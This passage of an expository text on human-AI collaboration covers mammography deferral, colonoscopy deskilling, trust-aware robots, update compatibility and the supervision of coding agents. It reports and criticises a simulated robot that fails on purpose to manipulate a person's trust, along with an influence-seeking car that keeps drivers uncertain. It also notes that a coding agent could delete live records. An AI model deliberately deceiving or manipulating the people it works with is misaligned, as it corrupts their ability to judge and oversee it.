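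A simpler rule would send the radiologist every case where the AI is unsure. Those cases would include the scans with faint specks, which the radiologist reads less accurately than the AI does, so the total would rise to 7.4. A good deferral rule must therefore account for where the person makes mistakes as well as where the AI does.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so a system that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time but miss every cancer. The rule for dividing the reading therefore has to compare expected harm rather than accuracy, counting a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm and adding the cost of the radiologist's time.

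Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 80,000 women give an idea of the trade-off. The last column uses their assumption of 50 scans an hour:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | About 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | About 33 minutes |

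If the AI alone had cleared every scan scored 1 to 7, the programme would have missed at least six of the 244 cancers it found and saved about 600 hours of reading. This may be worthwhile if radiologists spend those hours on patients who need them more, but it could be hard to defend to the women whose cancers were missed.

A radiologist may also know things that the image doesn't show. Radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because they had reported a symptom such as a lump. An AI that cleared these scans without a radiologist would need another way to catch such cases.

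In a Spanish trial of this kind of deferral, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied two reading strategies to the mammograms of 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every scan. In the second, the AI cleared the low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the scans under the second strategy. That strategy found 15% more cancers but also raised recalls by almost 15%. Since the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same, false alarms must have risen by about the same percentage as cancers found. MASAI saved less work but avoided that increase, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different procedures in different countries.

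### What a deferral rule has to know about the doctor

In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, a method that trains an AI to take account of the person it defers to. Earlier methods mostly applied a fixed penalty whenever the AI handed over a case, regardless of who received it. Madras and colleagues instead used a record of the person's past decisions, so that the AI could concentrate on cases the person gets wrong and leave the ones they handle well to them.

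Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) found a way to do this with an ordinary classifier. They gave it one extra possible answer, "defer". In training, the classifier is penalised on each past case by

−log p(correct answer) − m × log p(defer)

where p is the share of its confidence that the classifier puts on an answer, and m is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The second term rewards the classifier for deferring on the kinds of case the person gets right. With enough data, the confidence it puts on "defer" becomes proportional to the person's chance of being right, and the confidence it puts on each other answer becomes proportional to that answer's chance of being right.

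For example, suppose a scan has an 80% chance of being normal and a 20% chance of showing cancer, and the radiologist is right on 90% of similar scans. The classifier's confidence in "normal", "cancer" and "defer" will be in the ratio 80:20:90, so it defers. If the radiologist were right on only 70% of such scans, it would label the scan "normal" itself.

The method requires a radiologist's decisions on many past cases with known answers, but no information about how the radiologist reasons. Screening provides few useful cases. A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will see about 25 cancers that screening can find. In the first 80,000 women in MASAI, all 16 radiologists together found six cancers among scans scored 1 to 7, far too few to estimate how often any one radiologist misses such a cancer.

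The AI can also change over time, so the point at which it should defer will move. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers given a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, which would let a programme send fewer of them to a single reader. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which had grown since the scan.

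These methods also assume that the person's errors will stay the same once the rule is in use. A radiologist who receives only scans scored 10 will find cancer in one of every 14 women instead of one in 200, and may read differently as a result. Working with AI may also change how well doctors perform without it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

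In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which the equipment automatically turned it on some days and off on others. This let the researchers compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, while the doctors got used to it.

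| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the fall, these doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found one.

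Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas no more often than they had before it was introduced. After its introduction, they found them more often with it on than off, so data from that period alone would suggest that the AI had helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in those trials also switched between working with and without it.

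Two larger studies suggest that doctors getting worse without AI doesn't explain all of its apparent benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The comparison doctors worked at separate hospitals, so they were less likely to have grown used to AI, and AI still raised detection. In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read scans with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If AI had made them worse at reading without it, they should have found fewer cancers than usual in the scans they read unaided. But they found 5.0 per 1,000 women, about the rate in the screening programme when Lång and colleagues planned the trial.

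### Other explanations for the fall

All four Polish centres started using AI within three weeks of one another, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Something else that changed that winter could therefore have caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues list changes over time and differences between the two patient groups among the study's limitations.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which made almost no difference to the result, but for 37% of the unaided examinations they did not know why the patient had come.

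The fall was also uneven. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those early rates were partly luck. I estimate from the published figures that the five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the missing detections but did only about a quarter of the unaided examinations. At their earlier rate, the women would have found adenomas in about 65 patients in the second period, but they found them in 39. The 14 men would have found them in about 120 patients, but found them in 106.

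Doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that the missing adenomas were mostly less serious.

Budzyń and colleagues argued that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. Replying to other doctors' letters to the journal about the study, they called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine. That seems right, because the study is a good reason to look for deskilling but isn't strong enough to establish it.

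### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too.) They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across:

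| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients where needed, the researchers found no significant difference in either group between the periods before and after AI use. The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and only while they were using it.

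The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of their second test, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with AI than without, so perhaps they had never relied on it much. The Norwegian results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

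For three years, Takayuki Okumura's team in Japan followed doctors who worked both with and without AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were best at finding adenomas improved. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some deskilling.

Henry and East's *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% of those with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that these were only 31 and 16 cancers, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways nobody had recorded. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and a box around a small polyp seems unlikely to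 make a doctor overlook something that large. Differences between patients seem a more likely explanation, but only a randomised trial could settle the question.

### Lost skill, reduced attention and skills never learned

A fall in unaided performance can have different causes. A doctor may have lost a skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned. Or the doctor may still have the skill but look less carefully because they are in the habit of waiting for the AI to point things out. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never have learned to search the bowel unaided.

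In the Polish study, reduced attention seems more likely than lost skill. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and people with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to spot adenomas in three months while still looking for them every week. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. An attention problem might also disappear quickly once the AI is gone, which would fit the Norwegian result.

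van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, add a more favourable possibility. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. A doctor who leaves the spotting of growths to the AI may spend more time making sure that the camera sees behind every fold. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. It is a reasonable distinction, though the Polish study has no data on whether the doctors did anything else better.

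Much less is known about trainees. The less experienced Norwegian doctors maintained their performance without AI, but they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and then worked without AI in its first phase, so they had already learned the basics unaided. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which found that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. AI may therefore help trainees learn what to look for, though it may also reduce how much they practice looking. Whether AI helps or hinders learning is also a question for programmers who learn their trade with it.

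### Keeping unaided skill

People disagree about whether it matters if doctors get worse without AI, so long as they always have it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre described one side as asking "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other as worrying that an unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. The Polish figures give the first side little support, because doctors using AI found no more than the same doctors had found without it a few months earlier. Doctors also need their own skill to notice what the AI misses.

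Most of the proposed remedies resemble Bainbridge's advice to give operators regular manual practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and recording each doctor's performance separately with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions and structured tests of competence for trainees. Budzyń and colleagues suggest trying cognitive forcing. The proposals are sensible, but the letters include no test of whether these measures preserve doctors' skill.

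The Polish study casts doubt on whether time without AI is enough to maintain doctors' performance. After the AI was introduced, the equipment turned it off for 47% of examinations, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice, yet detection still fell. If reduced attention was the cause, doctors may need feedback on their performance on days without AI, not just more of those days.

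To have an 80% chance of noticing that one doctor's detection rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the fall and another 820 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 in the first period. A hospital could find out much sooner by testing doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas, and no patient would have to go without AI for the sake of the doctor's practice. This would be less realistic, since doctors who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

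Hospitals that use deferral would need such tests anyway. In autumn 2021, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 28 of every 100 unaided examinations, but by the following spring they found them in only 22. A rule based on the autumn records would have kept sending them cases based on the earlier rate.

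## Machines that adapt to their human partners: a table-clearing robot and updated classifiers

Designers could build machines that keep track of the person they work with and adjust as they go, instead of using a fixed rule based on a doctor's old records. People also adjust to machines, and what they have learned about a machine can become wrong when its developers change it.

### A robot that estimates trust

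Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot arm that clears a table beside a person who may step in. They described it in "Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration" (2018) and extended the work in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or moves the object themselves. Participants knew the scoring:

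| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot cannot observe trust directly, so its software treats trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and keeps a probability for each value. The method is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of planning when part of the situation is hidden. It works in three steps:

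1. The model predicts how trust will change after each outcome. Chen and colleagues fitted this part to data from 222 online participants, who rated their trust after every object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, especially when it had been high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.
2. The model predicts whether the person will step in. It turns trust into b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with this object. The probability that the person lets the robot carry on is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−v</sup>), where v = b × (score for success) + (1 − b) × (score for failure).
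3. The robot chooses the action with the best expected total score over the whole task, which includes the effect of each action on later trust.

If a person gives the robot the same chance with every object, the formula predicts that they will let it carry on this often:

| Person's estimate of success | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 70% | 67% | 55% | 35% |
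| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust matters much more for the glass than for a bottle, because dropping a bottle carries no penalty. If three successful bottles raise the person's estimate from 50% to 90%, a reliable robot's expected score from the glass rises from about 0.1 points to 2.6. The robot therefore moves the bottles first.

The person's reactions are also evidence about their trust. Suppose a new partner is equally likely to estimate the robot's chances at 50% or at 90%. If the partner lets the robot take a bottle, the probability that they are the more trusting type rises only from 50% to 53%. If they let it take the can, it rises to 75%. The can is a better test because the two types differ more in how they react to it.

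The planner in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also models the person's trust as a hidden state that affects whether they take over when the robot meets an incident.

### What the user studies found

Chen and colleagues tested the robot with 201 people who watched videos online and chose at each step whether to intervene, and with 20 people who worked beside the real arm. In each study, about half the participants worked with the trust-aware robot, and the rest worked with one that ignored trust and went for the highest score first, so it began with the glass.

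Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both studies. In the online study, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody in the trust-aware group stopped it from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

Surprisingly, average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success with the glass raised trust enough to offset the extra interventions. If so, the trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass when people were ready to let it, not because they trusted it more on average.

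The robot never dropped anything in these studies, so stepping in was always a mistake. The results therefore show less under-reliance, but not whether people would have stopped the robot when they should have. The studies also did not include a robot that always took the bottles first and the glass last, which might have done just as well without estimating anything. The case for modelling trust is fairly weak here, because a version of the model that ignored trust fitted people's choices almost as well with fewer parameters.

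### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. An attempt to move the glass would then score an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team does better if the person steps in. The robot had to reach for every object and could not speak. Its best plan was to reach for the glass first, before any success made the person trust it more.

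The researchers then let the simulated robot fail on purpose and cut the score for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot now reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, their trust was probably already low, and the robot went on without failing on purpose. If the person let it carry on, it deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that the person would be more likely to stop it.

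Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points. This is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original score of 1 point per bottle, the reduction would have to be about 38 percentage points, which may be why the researchers lowered the score.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, while a robot that only maximised trust averaged −1.65. The difference is small compared with the 9 points lost when a glass breaks, but it supports the claim that maximising trust can lower a team's score. Chen and colleagues did not test the deliberate failures on people.

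### When either side may give way

Chen's robot and its partner agree about what needs doing. In other tasks, a person and a robot may favour different ways of doing the job, and one has to adapt to the other. In the doctoral thesis *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) argued that robots with access to vast amounts of information should actively guide people, taking into account the quality of their decisions.

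Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, tested this with a simulated robot that helps a person carry a table through a door. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forwards. The researchers designed the task so that people would tend to prefer the robot to face away from the door. If the person and the robot turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

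The robot begins by turning the table in the better direction, and estimates how likely the person is to switch to that direction after a disagreement. If it starts with five equally likely values for this probability (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), the average is 50%. The average falls to 25% after the person refuses to switch once, and to 17% after a second refusal. If the person keeps refusing, the robot eventually does better by turning the table the person's way.

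How far back the robot looks also matters. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot considered only the previous step, and in 23% of cases it and the person kept switching at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to pass in a narrow street. The researchers fixed this by having the robot consider the previous three steps.

The main experiment had 69 online participants, all of whom had first chosen the worse direction. With the mutually adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people ended up carrying the table the better way, compared with 6 of 23 with a robot that had learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to switch to finish the task. People rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive one, and a fifth of them made negative comments about its behaviour.

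In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to direct a real robot arm towards one of two bottles. Because only the robot could move the arm, software designed solely to complete the task could have ignored the joystick. The researchers therefore gave the robot 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and deducted 0.32 for each step in which it and the person appeared to be heading for different bottles. Three steps of disagreement removed 0.96 points, almost all the advantage of the better bottle, so persisting with that bottle was worthwhile only if the person was likely to switch soon.

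| Robot | What happened | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Never gave way (18 people) | Always reached the better bottle | Lowest |
| Mutually adaptive (16) | 9 people went for the better bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once | 3.9 out of 5 |
| Always followed the person (17) | 15 people got their first choice every time | Not significantly different from the adaptive robot |

These results look like a good compromise between performance and trust, but the groups may have received different instructions. The researchers told the second and third groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but did not report telling the first group this. The first group's trust may have been lower partly because the robot's behaviour surprised them.

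The other problem is that, after each participant chose a bottle, the researchers declared the other one better. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and nothing visible favoured either. Three quarters of the adaptive group therefore gave way at least once without any evidence that the robot was right. If the robot had been wrong, the same willingness to adapt would have been over-reliance.

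### A car that keeps other drivers guessing

Robots can also be too accommodating. If a self-driving car always gives way when merging, commuters who meet it every morning may learn to block it. Earlier controllers dealt with this by driving unpredictably, which made drivers cautious but also uncomfortable.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller that trades influence against trust. It estimates φ, the driver's belief that the car will give way, and chooses manoeuvres that keep one of these two costs low:

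influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

H is the driver's uncertainty about what the car will do. It is highest, at 1, when φ is 50%, and falls to 0 when the driver is certain either way. If H is the usual entropy measure, the costs are:

| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
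| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

A car designed to gain influence acts to keep the driver unsure, while one designed to gain trust aims to be predictable and accommodating. The adaptive version switches between these two goals from one merge to the next. Its goal is influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ has risen above 70%. In every version, the planner effectively rules out manoeuvres with too high a risk of collision or of failing to merge.

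In a driving simulator, 30 people each faced all three versions for 20 merges. They then rated them from 1 to 7, with these median results:

| | Trust-seeking | Adaptive | Influence-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers increasingly took advantage of the trust-seeking car over repeated merges. The adaptive car limited this about as well as the influence-seeking car did, and drivers trusted it significantly more. Mun and colleagues also ran the adaptive method on a real vehicle, which repeatedly merged in front of a car with a human driver.

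A trust rating of 3 out of 7 is still below the midpoint, and the drivers may have been right to rate the car that low, since it was competing with them for space rather than helping them. The "trust cost" measures how predictable and accommodating the car seems. This is a reason to trust the car, but it isn't a measure of the drivers' trust.

### When managing trust becomes manipulation

People judge a machine partly by its record, and a robot that sometimes fails on purpose makes that record unreliable. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, and the deliberate failures would work only as long as that remained true.

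The robot fails on purpose only when trust is too high, and someone who stops it before it breaks the glass is better off. But the failures make the person's beliefs more accurate only about the glass. The person now wrongly believes that the robot can't carry bottles. In Lee and See's terms, the deliberate failures lower the overall level of trust but also make it less specific.

One way to separate acceptable influence from manipulation is to ask whether a method would still work if the robot announced it. Starting with the bottles would still work, because a person who knows the plan can learn from watching the robot lift them. Dropping the bottles on purpose would not work, because a person who knew about it would ignore those failures and might start to doubt that other failures were genuine.

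The joystick experiment partly passes this test. People in the adaptive group knew that the robot might not follow their inputs, and most of them still gave way. The robot gave way to those who insisted. But the researchers do not report telling participants that the robot was estimating how easily they would give in.

A robot can also influence people by showing them what it can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between the best immediate action and an action that reveals its capabilities. In an experiment with people, teams performed significantly better with this robot than with policies that assumed people would adapt to the robot completely. In Chen's simulation, an even simpler solution would have been a light or a recorded message warning that the robot was likely to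 drop the glass. This would have been honest, and would have worked without losing any bottles.

These replies depend on the robot and the person having the same goal. In the table-clearing task they share a score, so a robot that corrects the person's trust also helps that person. In a merge, the car gains the space that the other driver gives up, and the influence-seeking version works by keeping that driver uncertain. A company could use the same kind of model to keep customers relying on a product that serves them badly, because the planner maximizes whatever score its designers give it.

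### Updating an AI that people have learned to use

People also adapt to machines that do not adapt to them, by learning where the machines fail. An update can make this knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied how to prevent this. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients, even though the AI is more accurate overall.

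Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and 0 means it gets everything wrong that the old version got right.

To test the effect on people, paid online workers played a game with an AI called Marvin. Marvin labelled objects as defective or not, and the player could accept the label or have the correct answer computed. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. Because Marvin was right 80% of the time, a player who always accepted would break even on average. To earn money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

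Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and that these are the ones Marvin gets wrong. A player who has learned this computes the blue squares and accepts Marvin's answer on the other 80 objects, earning $3.20. Here are two possible updates, each of which raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%:

| | Compatibility | Earnings with the old habit | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
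| Fixes 5 blue squares | 80/80 = 100% | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Fixes 15 blue squares, fails on 10 other objects | 70/80 = 87.5% | $1.20 | $3.40 |

After the second update, a player with the old habit accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Their earnings fall by more than 60%, even though Marvin has improved and 87.5% compatibility sounds high. Even the first update earns the player nothing extra at first, because they no longer accept Marvin's answers about blue squares. They benefit from the improvement only once they try those answers again, as with the photocopier sorter that someone has stopped using.

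In the experiment, players judged 150 objects, and an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did worse with an incompatible update than they would have with no update, but better with a compatible one. The disruption was temporary, because players learned the new pattern from the result of each choice. Doctors, who get slower feedback, would presumably take longer.

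The correct labels in the game were deliberately random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. This design isolates the effect of knowing the AI's weaknesses, but it leaves out the medical knowledge that might help a doctor notice a new kind of mistake.

### Training an update to keep its users' knowledge valid

Ordinary retraining does not preserve what users have learned about a classifier. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 cases, retrained them on 5,000 and compared the two versions. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The quality score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one.

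| Prediction | Quality before | Quality after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |

When predicting hospital deaths, the better model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old model had gotten right. Small neural networks also had low compatibility, between 53% and 76%. But going from 200 training cases to 5,000 is a drastic change, and a routine update to a mature product may disrupt much less.

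The remedy is to change what the training process penalises. The ordinary penalty, or loss, for each case is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old version got right, and zero on the others. With λ set to 1, a mistake on a case where users could rely on the old version counts double.

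For example, suppose the old version was right about patient 1 and wrong about patients 2 and 3. The developer has two candidate updates, which give these probabilities to the correct answers:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Ordinary loss | New loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 40% | 90% | 90% | 1.13 | 2.04 |
| Update B | 90% | 60% | 40% | 1.53 | 1.64 |

Each update gets two of the three patients right. Ordinary training selects update A, which fixes both old mistakes but gets patient 1 wrong. With λ at 1, training selects update B, which fixes one mistake and introduces none. The selection switches from A to B when λ rises above 0.5.

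Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one, but this pushes it to copy the old version's mistakes too. The various penalties they tried could usually improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of quality, but beyond a certain point, more compatibility made the new model noticeably worse. A developer might reasonably accept some new errors if the update prevents more serious ones, but would then need to tell users where the new errors are.

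The compatibility score also gives every past success equal weight, whether or not anyone relied on it. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method to weigh new errors differently for each user. In one set of results, the best version for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely. With personalised updates, two doctors in the same hospital could get different answers about the same patient.

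### Few studies of both sides changing

Researchers define "co-adaptation" differently. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines it as at least two parties changing their behaviour or mental models concurrently while they collaborate. The table-carrying robot meets this definition, though only for a few minutes at a time, but Marvin does not because its updates did not take into account what each player had learned.

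Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and recorded who adapted to whom:

| Adaptation | Works |
|---|---|
| The AI adapts to people | 8 |
| People adapt to the AI | 12 |
| Each adapts to the other | 7 |
| None | 23 |

Only 11 of the 50 observed more than one episode of people working with the AI. These numbers are not estimates for the whole field, because Moghaddam and Alipour wanted to cover every kind of mechanism, not every study, and stopped searching when new works no longer added a category. Even so, they were looking for adaptation and found none in almost half their sample. *Becoming Team Members* similarly criticizes work on mutual adaptation for often studying short, single interactions. It argues that partners need repeated interactions, in which they first adjust to each other, often without noticing, and then talk about what has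 changed.

The few studies with repeated interactions give little reason to assume that teams improve with time. In a follow-up experiment with 43 people, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa found no support for their hypothesis that people who resisted the table-carrying robot would trust it more over repeated trials and then become more willing to adapt. In another experiment, with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when passing the robot in a corridor. Willingness to adapt may therefore be partly a stable trait, which a robot could learn about but not easily change.

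*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) followed 22 teams over several sessions. Some were all human, while others included a supposed AI that a human expert secretly controlled. The all-human teams performed significantly better overall, though not on easy tasks, and they gained more from experience. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference, since an expert controlled the "AI". People may have coordinated less well with a partner they believed to be a machine, or the expert may have behaved differently while posing as one. The study shows how people adapt to an apparent AI, but it didn't test how a real one would adapt to them.

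The colonoscopy studies lasted much longer, up to three years in Japan, but they measured changes in the doctors and did not test software that adjusted to each doctor's changing skill. Mun's drivers and controller did respond to each other, but for only 20 merges per version. No study here follows professionals and an adaptive AI through months of real work.

### Sensing trust from the body

Asking people how much they trust a system interrupts their work, and waiting for them to overrule it may take too long. Some researchers therefore want to estimate trust from physical signals. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for emergency teams that would estimate a person's workload, stress, emotion and trust from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, combined with information about the AI's performance and the situation.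 The system would then adjust its explanations. For example, an overloaded operator would get a short summary, and someone new to the task would get simpler guidance.

The proposal is a conceptual framework, offered as a foundation for future research. Some of its rules would help if the sensors worked, since a person under pressure may be unable to read a long explanation. One worrying rule is to give "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust" when the AI performs badly. A correction or fallback could protect the operator, but reassurance could make them follow a failing system when their trust ought to fall.

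De Visser, Momen and colleagues, in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, also want people and machines to adjust to each other continuously. In one test they report, people supervised four drones, one of which was unreliable. Feedback about the drones' reliability helped people calibrate their trust, but they still trusted the three perfect drones less than people did when all four were perfect. Muir and Moray had found that distrust did not spread to separate equipment in their milk plant. Distrust may spread more easily between machines that look alike. A sensor that detected a general loss of trust would not show which drone had caused it.

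In another test, de Visser and colleagues found that people's electrical brain responses differed when they watched highly reliable and less reliable automation. This is a promising sign that people's brains register a machine's errors in a measurable way. But researchers usually average such responses over many repetitions, and an officer or a doctor has to decide about one recommendation at a time. The result also does not establish that a headset could detect when someone is about to accept a wrong answer, because it concerns only the reliability of the automation.

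## Supervising AI agents that write and run software

Software developers are among the few professionals whose work with AI leaves detailed records spanning months. Many now use coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands and test their own work. A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a payment system. The agent searches the code, plans a change, makes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, sometimes working for hours.

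Developers who use AI agents write less code and supervise more. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and found four kinds of supervision. Developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, watch it work, and review the code afterwards. Many agents also stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file.

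### Why live systems raise the stakes

Faulty code usually does no harm until someone releases it, so a reviewer has a chance to catch it, but a faulty command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. An agent with access to a live database can delete customers' records, and the deletion will not appear in the code that the developer reviews later.

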